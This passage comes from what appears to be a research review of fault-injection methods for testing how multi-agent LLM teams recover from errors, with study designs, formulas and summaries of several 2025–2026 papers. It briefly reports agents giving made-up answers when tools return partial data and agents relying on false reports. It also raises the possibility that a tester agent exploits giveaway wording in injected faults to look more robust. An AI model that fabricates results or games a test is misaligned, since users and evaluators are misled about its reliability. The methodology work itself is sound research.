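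Results also depend on whether a test scores an agent's first action or its final position. In the airline runs where the evidence arrived late, 26 of 27 agents had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end. Where the evidence arrived early but the agent relied on the false report anyway, 14 of 17 still endorsed the claim at the end. An agent that corrects itself late may pass a test of final beliefs, but a customer may already have acted on what it said. GPT-5's low score under MAS-FIRE's blind-trust fault is similarly hard to interpret, because it came from following the experimenters' order not to check.

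### How to test prediction across teams

None of the fault-injection experiments on agent teams, including AutoInject and Zhou and colleagues' 29,000 runs, measures the same teams' recovery from injected and natural errors separately and correlates the two. Such a study may not exist yet. It would be the agent-team equivalent of the coupling studies in software testing.

In the basic design, the researchers would estimate two quantities for each team: $I$, the share of injected errors from which it recovers, and $N$, the share of natural errors from which it recovers. A team recovers from an error if its final result is still correct. To estimate $N$, annotators would have to find errors in successful runs as well as failed ones, without knowing how each run ended, so that the outcome does not bias their labels.

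The study would need about 30 teams, many more than any experiment so far, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. More runs of the same six teams would not replace additional teams, although each team does need enough runs. Suppose that true recovery rates are near 50% and vary between teams with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the true correlation between $I$ and $N$ is 0.8. Random variation would reduce the expected measured correlation to about 0.53 with 50 errors of each kind per team, or to about 0.71 with 200.

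Collecting 200 errors of each kind per team would mean 12,000 errors across 30 teams. If most runs contain a natural error, the number of runs needed would be within the scale of existing experiments. Finding and labelling the natural errors in thousands of long traces would probably cost more than running the teams.

**Controlling for ability.** Differences in model strength could produce a correlation by themselves. The simplest solution is to run all the team designs on one model and then repeat the comparison on another. The designs collected in *MASLab* would make this easier. If the teams use different models, the researchers can calculate the partial correlation, which estimates how $I$ and $N$ are related among teams of equal ability $B$:

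$$r_{IN\cdot B}=\frac{r_{IN}-r_{IB}\,r_{NB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{IB}^2)(1-r_{NB}^2)}}$$

Suppose that $I$ and $N$ have a correlation of 0.7, which looks impressive, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with ability. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{0.7-0.8\times0.8}{1-0.8^2}=0.17$$

so injection would add very little to what an ordinary ability test already predicts.

The measure of ability should come from the underlying model working alone on separate tasks. The team's score without injected faults would be a poor choice because it already depends on how well the team recovers from natural errors, so controlling for it would remove part of the effect under study.

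**Choosing the tasks.** Injected and natural errors should come from the same tasks, preferably ones that each model solves in some runs and fails in others. If researchers inject faults only into easy tasks while natural errors occur mostly on hard ones, a difference between $I$ and $N$ may reflect task difficulty rather than the origin of the error. Runs with injected faults also need matching runs without them.

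The study should score both kinds of error with the same method and check that method against human judgement, because the choice of method can greatly change the measured effect of a fault. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* compares 1,085 pairs of single-agent runs, where one run in each pair had a wrong value injected into its first tool call. When a program checked the tool calls and final answer against the correct values, injection raised the error rate by 22 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rise was 2.5 points when a panel of three language models scored the runs with only a description of the task as a reference. Under a simple text-matching rule, injection slightly reduced the error rate.

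The scoring method also changed the ranking of the seven models almost completely. The same 306 runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under text matching and 5.6% under the stricter program. Injection hardly affected this model, but only because it rarely ran tools and so seldom received a faulty result. Researchers who didn't check whether each fault had reached the agent could mistake this for robustness.

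Automatic judges can be biased against runs with injected faults. In tests by He and colleagues, one language-model judge was given a description of the injected fault. It wrongly reported that the agent had relied on false information in 16 of 20 faulty runs where the agent had not, but in only 5 of 32 runs without a fault. The judge seems to have treated the presence of a fault as evidence that the agent believed it. Such a judge would make teams look worse under injected faults than under natural errors even if they handled both equally well.

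A high partial correlation would support using injection to rank teams, but it would not show that the recovery rates are similar. To test that, the researchers would compare $I$ with $N$ directly. If $I$ exceeded $N$ by about 20 points in every team, they could subtract 20 from $I$ to estimate $N$. But the DataTrace results suggest that the difference may vary in both size and direction.

To test whether a defence against injected errors also works against natural ones, researchers would run each team with and without it under both kinds of error. Suppose an Inspector raised the rental team's recovery rate from 50% to 90% for injected errors, but only from 50% to 55% for natural errors. The defence would have lost most of its benefit on natural errors, but the team could still rank above others on both measures. The researchers should choose the injected faults and the defence before they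 look at the natural errors, since otherwise they could keep adjusting both until the results agreed.

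## How can injected faults be made closer to natural errors?

The most direct way is to let the tested agents make the errors themselves and then continue the run from there. This preserves the context that led to the error, which most injectors lose. Researchers can also adapt known failures, mislead several agents at once, or adjust the scores afterwards. There is no direct evidence yet that any of these methods helps fault injection better predict how an agent team handles its natural errors.

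### Replaying errors from real runs

To replay a natural error, an experimenter finds it in a trace, restores everything the agents had seen and done before it, puts the original mistake back and lets the team continue. Restoring the whole context is important because a coder agent that has just written the right formula can notice a wrong one.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, come close to this with single agents. They wanted to know whether a language model can diagnose a failed run well enough to rescue it with one corrected action. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The procedure has four steps:

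1. An agent attempts a task, and a program compares the final refunds, stock levels and emails with the correct ones.
2. If the agent fails, the system repeats its recorded actions up to a chosen step and checks that every tool result matches the recording exactly.
3. A corrected action replaces the agent's own, and the same agent continues from there five times.
4. As a control, the agent's original action goes back in at the same step, followed by another five continuations.

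The score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate in the control. When the original action was the mistake, the control also replays a natural, on-policy error, and its success rate measures how often the agent recovers without help.

In the 62 failures that Canale and Soulis used, agents recovered only 3.5% of the time when restarted with their original action. This isn't a general recovery rate, because the failures were chosen for being hard to recover from. Of 124 suitable failures, Canale and Soulis kept the 78 that the agent repeated in at least two of three attempts, then removed any from which it recovered more than once in five replays. This selection makes sense for testing diagnosis, but a robustness test would also have to include errors that agents recover from.

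Replay also needs an environment that behaves the same way each time. The simulated back office does, but a live website may not. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how randomness and hidden state affect replay in AppWorld, and which reconstructed contexts are good enough to analyse. *VERSE* (2026), which injects faults into 297 successful coding traces, first replays each trace unchanged and continues only if the replay still solves the task.

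A replayed error is on-policy only for the model that made it, so the real incidents in DataTrace, which came from human users, would not be on-policy for any agent. Errors also go out of date when a model changes. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes a training method that addresses this by using the model's most recent mistakes first.

The restart point also matters. In *SCOPE* (2026), one model had to complete another model's flawed solutions to reasoning problems. The more of the flawed solution it received, the less often it recovered. Even in the group of solutions it handled best, its recovery rate fell to about 35% when it received 80% of a solution. An experimenter who restarts a team long after the error may therefore measure much lower robustness than one who restarts it immediately.

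### Sampling until the model errs

An experimenter can pause a run just before an agent acts and sample many alternative outputs from the agent's model, instead of searching old traces for errors. Most of these outputs will be fine, but some will contain errors the model itself made in that context. The team then continues from each erroneous output, and from a similar number of correct outputs as a control.

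If the rental team's planner errs once in 50 attempts and a full run takes 20 model calls, collecting 100 planner errors from ordinary runs takes about 100,000 calls. Sampling only the planner until it has made 100 errors takes about 5,000 calls, and finishing those 100 runs takes another 1,900. The total is about one-fourteenth as many calls, although the control runs add a little.

No published robustness test of agent teams seems to work this way. Canale and Soulis sample what happens after an error, but not the error itself. The results from Wu and colleagues are a good reason to try it, because their artificial errors reproduced nearly all of the natural ones, yet models still didn't learn to correct themselves from them.

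The main difficulty is recognizing the errors. A program can check whether a plan mentions the charging rule, but it will miss any mistake that nobody thought to look for. The experimenter also has to weight the errors by how often they occur. Suppose the planner errs in 40% of attempts at one task and 2% at another. Collecting ten errors from each would give the tasks equal weight, although the planner errs 20 times as often on the first. The coder and tester are also more likely to err on the harder task, so equal numbers would understate how often the agents' errors coincide.

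### AgenTracer's search for the decisive error

Most traces contain several mistakes, and only some of them matter. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction turns a failed run into a success. It finds this error by counterfactual replay, which means changing one step and rerunning the rest.

A language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the failed trace, any error messages and the correct answer to the task. It proposes a small correction to the first step, and the team continues from there. If the team still fails, the model restores the original step and tries the next one. The first step whose correction leads to success counts as the decisive error.

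In the rental team, this would ideally identify the planner's incomplete plan, even though correcting the coder's formula would also make the run succeed. An experimenter could then replay or resample the planner's error, knowing that it affected the result.

However, AgenTracer runs each correction only once, so a team that happens to succeed on a second try can make a harmless step look decisive. Canale and Soulis cite a dataset in which rerunning failed tasks without any guidance repaired 6.9% of them. If every rerun had that chance of succeeding by luck, a search would have about a 51% chance of stopping too soon within the first ten steps:

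$$1-(1-0.069)^{10}=0.51$$

Real reruns of the same task aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a control like the one in *ReplayRCA* would remove most of the problem.

The correcting model also knows the answer. It has instructions not to reveal the complete solution, but even a hint at step 1 could fix a run whose real mistake came at step 8. Some failures also have no single decisive error. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* that small errors may accumulate into large ones, although they too look for a single error because no suitable data exist for any other approach.

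AgenTracer uses both natural and injected failures. To make the injected ones, it takes successful runs, corrupts randomly chosen steps and keeps the runs that then fail. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to find decisive errors using over 2,000 failures of both kinds. Without seeing the correct answers, this model found the exact step in 20.7% of Who&When's failures from a hand-designed team and 37.3% of those from automatically designed teams. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 found 19.0% and 38.8%. These results are impressive for a small model, but they don't show whether the natural or the injected training examples helped.

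### CORRECT-Error's adapted failures

*CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CORRECT-Error, a dataset that bases its injected errors on particular human-labelled failures rather than on the name of a failure mode. For each successful run, a program finds the most similar failed run. GPT-5 then identifies where the same kind of mistake could occur in the successful run and how to adapt it, and a language model rewrites the message at that point in the original agent's style. This produced over 2,000 faulty traces, about 12 times as many as in Who&When.

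Yu and colleagues tested whether artificial failures look realistic by showing people an equal mix of artificial and natural ones. People judged 47.1% of the artificial failures to be natural, compared with only 42.3% of the natural ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly below chance, which is good evidence that the artificial failures look convincing.

The paper also reports that the judges unanimously mistook 52.9% of the artificial failures for natural ones, which can't be right if they made that mistake only 47.1% of the time. It gives the number of judges as four in one place and five in another. The overall result is encouraging, but these inconsistencies make the exact figures unreliable.

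Language models also often missed the injected errors. When Yu and colleagues asked models to spot an error at the moment it occurred, the models succeeded in only 21% of the runs where the error changed the final answer. There is no comparable figure for natural errors, so this doesn't show that models respond to both kinds of error in the same way.

Adapting known failures makes injected errors resemble natural ones more in type than in the circumstances in which they occur. For CORRECT-Error, a model is instructed to add a mistake to a run that was going well. The instructions also require the mistake to lead to a wrong final answer, so CORRECT-Error favours harmful errors, much as Aegis does. It also can't include types of mistake that are missing from its human-labelled examples.

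### One cause that misleads several agents

All of these methods change one agent's output at a time. To imitate a shared misunderstanding, an experimenter should change something that several agents rely on, before they read it. In the rental team, that means removing the charging rule from the planner's message before it is copied to the coder and the tester. Changing a shared document or tool result would work too. Aegis instead assigns each agent its errors separately.

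A misleading document can cause many more team errors when every agent reads it than when only one does. Suppose the document convinces 60% of the agents that read it, and agents that don't read it are always right. If one agent in a five-agent majority vote reads it, the majority is never wrong. If all five read it and judge it independently, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. An experiment comparing the two cases on the same tasks would show how much the team depends on its members having separate information.

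The experimenter also has to decide how often agents should err together. One approach is to measure the correlation between their natural errors, then use a shared cause in that proportion of runs and separate random faults in the rest. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, half of the runs would give all agents the same misleading information. The experimenter would still need to check the resulting correlation, because some agents may not believe that information.

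Placing a shared cause of error in the text doesn't reproduce the blind spots that agents share by running on the same model, which can cause mistakes even when the text is clear. Sampling the coder until it makes a mistake works better for this, provided that the tester runs on its usual model and its own mistakes are left alone.

### CatchBench's five checks

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) set out five checks that injected faults should pass before anyone relies on them. They needed such faults to test methods for detecting agent failures, because labelled natural examples of the failures they wanted were scarce. They planted two kinds of fault in the records of real runs. In one, a step relies on outdated information, and in the other, a step loses information it depends on.

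One version of the injected fault, the file version, alters the recorded links between steps that use the same file in software tasks. The other, the value version, changes a value in a tool call from a customer-service task, then recalculates the links from the altered record.

| Check | Requirement | File version | Value version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | The fault matches a documented way in which agents fail | Passed | Undetermined |
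| No giveaways | A method that only looks for signs of the injection cannot easily find the fault | Failed | Undetermined |
| Similar runs | Runs with and without the fault look alike overall | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Independent labels | The recorded location of the fault does not depend on a detection method | Passed | Passed |
| Human validation | People agree that the fault is real, and the links between steps are tracked rather than inferred | Not met | Not met |

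The file version failed because of how Zhao and colleagues had built the records. In a clean record, each step that uses a file links to the previous step that used it, and every injected fault broke this pattern. A simple rule that checked for broken links found all 188 faults and raised no false alarms in the 188 clean runs, without any analysis of what the agents were doing.

Six tests for giveaways in the value version found nothing suspicious, but Zhao and colleagues had shown that only three of the tests could find a giveaway, so they left the result undetermined. They don't treat either version as evidence of how well detection methods work, which is commendably strict.

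Even when a language model writes the error, the wording can reveal which step was altered. Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, adds an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step to make it err. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words in each step, without showing it the task or the rest of the run. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another agent. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% of the errors in the text games.

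A test with human judges, like CORRECT-Error's, isn't enough to rule out giveaways. The most informative words in the text games included "already", "so" and "now", which a human judge would hardly find suspicious.

Xu and Gao also compared injected and natural failures, using 468 runs from a dataset called AFTraj. One classifier used the words of each step, and the other used only features such as the step's position and length. The word-based classifier was more accurate on injected errors (64.2% compared with 44.6%) but less accurate on natural ones (58.1% compared with 63.1%). If a simple classifier can make use of the wording of injected errors, a tester agent might too, which would make its team look more robust than it is.

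CatchBench's checks are a sensible minimum, but they concern detection. Zhao and colleagues edited finished records without running the agents again, so they didn't need to check whether agents respond to an injected fault as they would to a natural error. A robustness test does need that check, and it also needs to cover the mix of error types and correlated errors, which CatchBench's checks leave out.

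### Reweighting the scores

If the injected faults have the wrong type mix, an experimenter can correct the average without running anything again. Let $p_i$ be the share of natural errors that belong to type $i$, and $R_i$ the team's robustness to injected faults of that type. The overall robustness is

$$R=\sum_i p_i R_i$$

Suppose a team scores 0.3 on system design faults, 0.6 on coordination faults and 0.9 on verification faults. The plain mean is 0.60. MAST's October shares for the three categories (coordination is what MAST calls misalignment) give a lower result:

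$$0.442\times0.3+0.323\times0.6+0.235\times0.9=0.54$$

The value depends on which natural mix is used. MAST's March shares would give 0.58, and the mixes from its comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same model and tasks would give 0.50 and 0.67. This variation is another reason to use the mix from the team under test.

Reweighting can also change a ranking. Xu and Gao found that a small trained classifier ranks above DeepSeek V4 Pro on AFTraj's official test set, where 66.3% of the failures are injected, but would rank below it if that share were under 63.0%. The classifier found 77.8% of the injected errors and 30.9% of the natural ones, while DeepSeek found 63.9% and 54.5%. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures were injected.

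Reweighting the fault types cannot correct a wrong score within a type. Suppose the team recovers from 60% of injected coordination faults but only 30% of natural ones, perhaps because the injected faults contradict the context. Its true overall robustness would then be 0.44, not 0.54, a larger error than the one reweighting corrected. Using narrower types would help only if it made the injected and natural errors within each type more alike.

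Reweighting also can't make up for missing fault types. If the experimenter had never injected verification faults, the formula would only narrow the overall score to between 0.33 and 0.56.

Correlated errors cause a different problem, because each $R_i$ comes from runs with one fault. The rental team might recover from 90% of the coder's errors and 90% of the tester's errors when only one of them is wrong, but never recover when both misread the charging rule in the same way. Any weighted average of the two scores would still be 90%. The experimenter would have to inject the shared misunderstanding, measure its score and include it as a separate type.

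### When unrealistic faults are better

Some conditions are too rare in natural runs to study properly. In customer-service tasks, for example, Zhao and colleagues found a place to inject outdated information in only 6 of the 660 runs. An artificial task designed to contain many such places would be less realistic but more useful for studying that fault.

Injected faults are also better for isolating causes, since the experimenter can change one thing and keep everything else the same. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) did this with single agents that use files, databases and a web server. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave a made-up or wrong answer in 35.2% of runs. This happened far less often when the tool refused access at the same point. The difference would be much harder to see in natural errors, because the tasks and the timing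 would differ too.

Kaynar and colleagues also made some of their faults more realistic without giving up control. They removed the agent's permission to read a file, so the error message came from the operating system instead of being invented. This works well for faults in tools, but no equivalent setting makes an agent misunderstand its task.

Tests that inject unrealistic faults support narrower conclusions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that test results support claims about a system in use only as far as the test conditions match actual use.

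It is also better to report rare, severe faults separately than to include them in a weighted average. A fault that makes up 0.01% of natural errors can change the average by at most 0.0001, even if the team never recovers from it and the consequences are disastrous.
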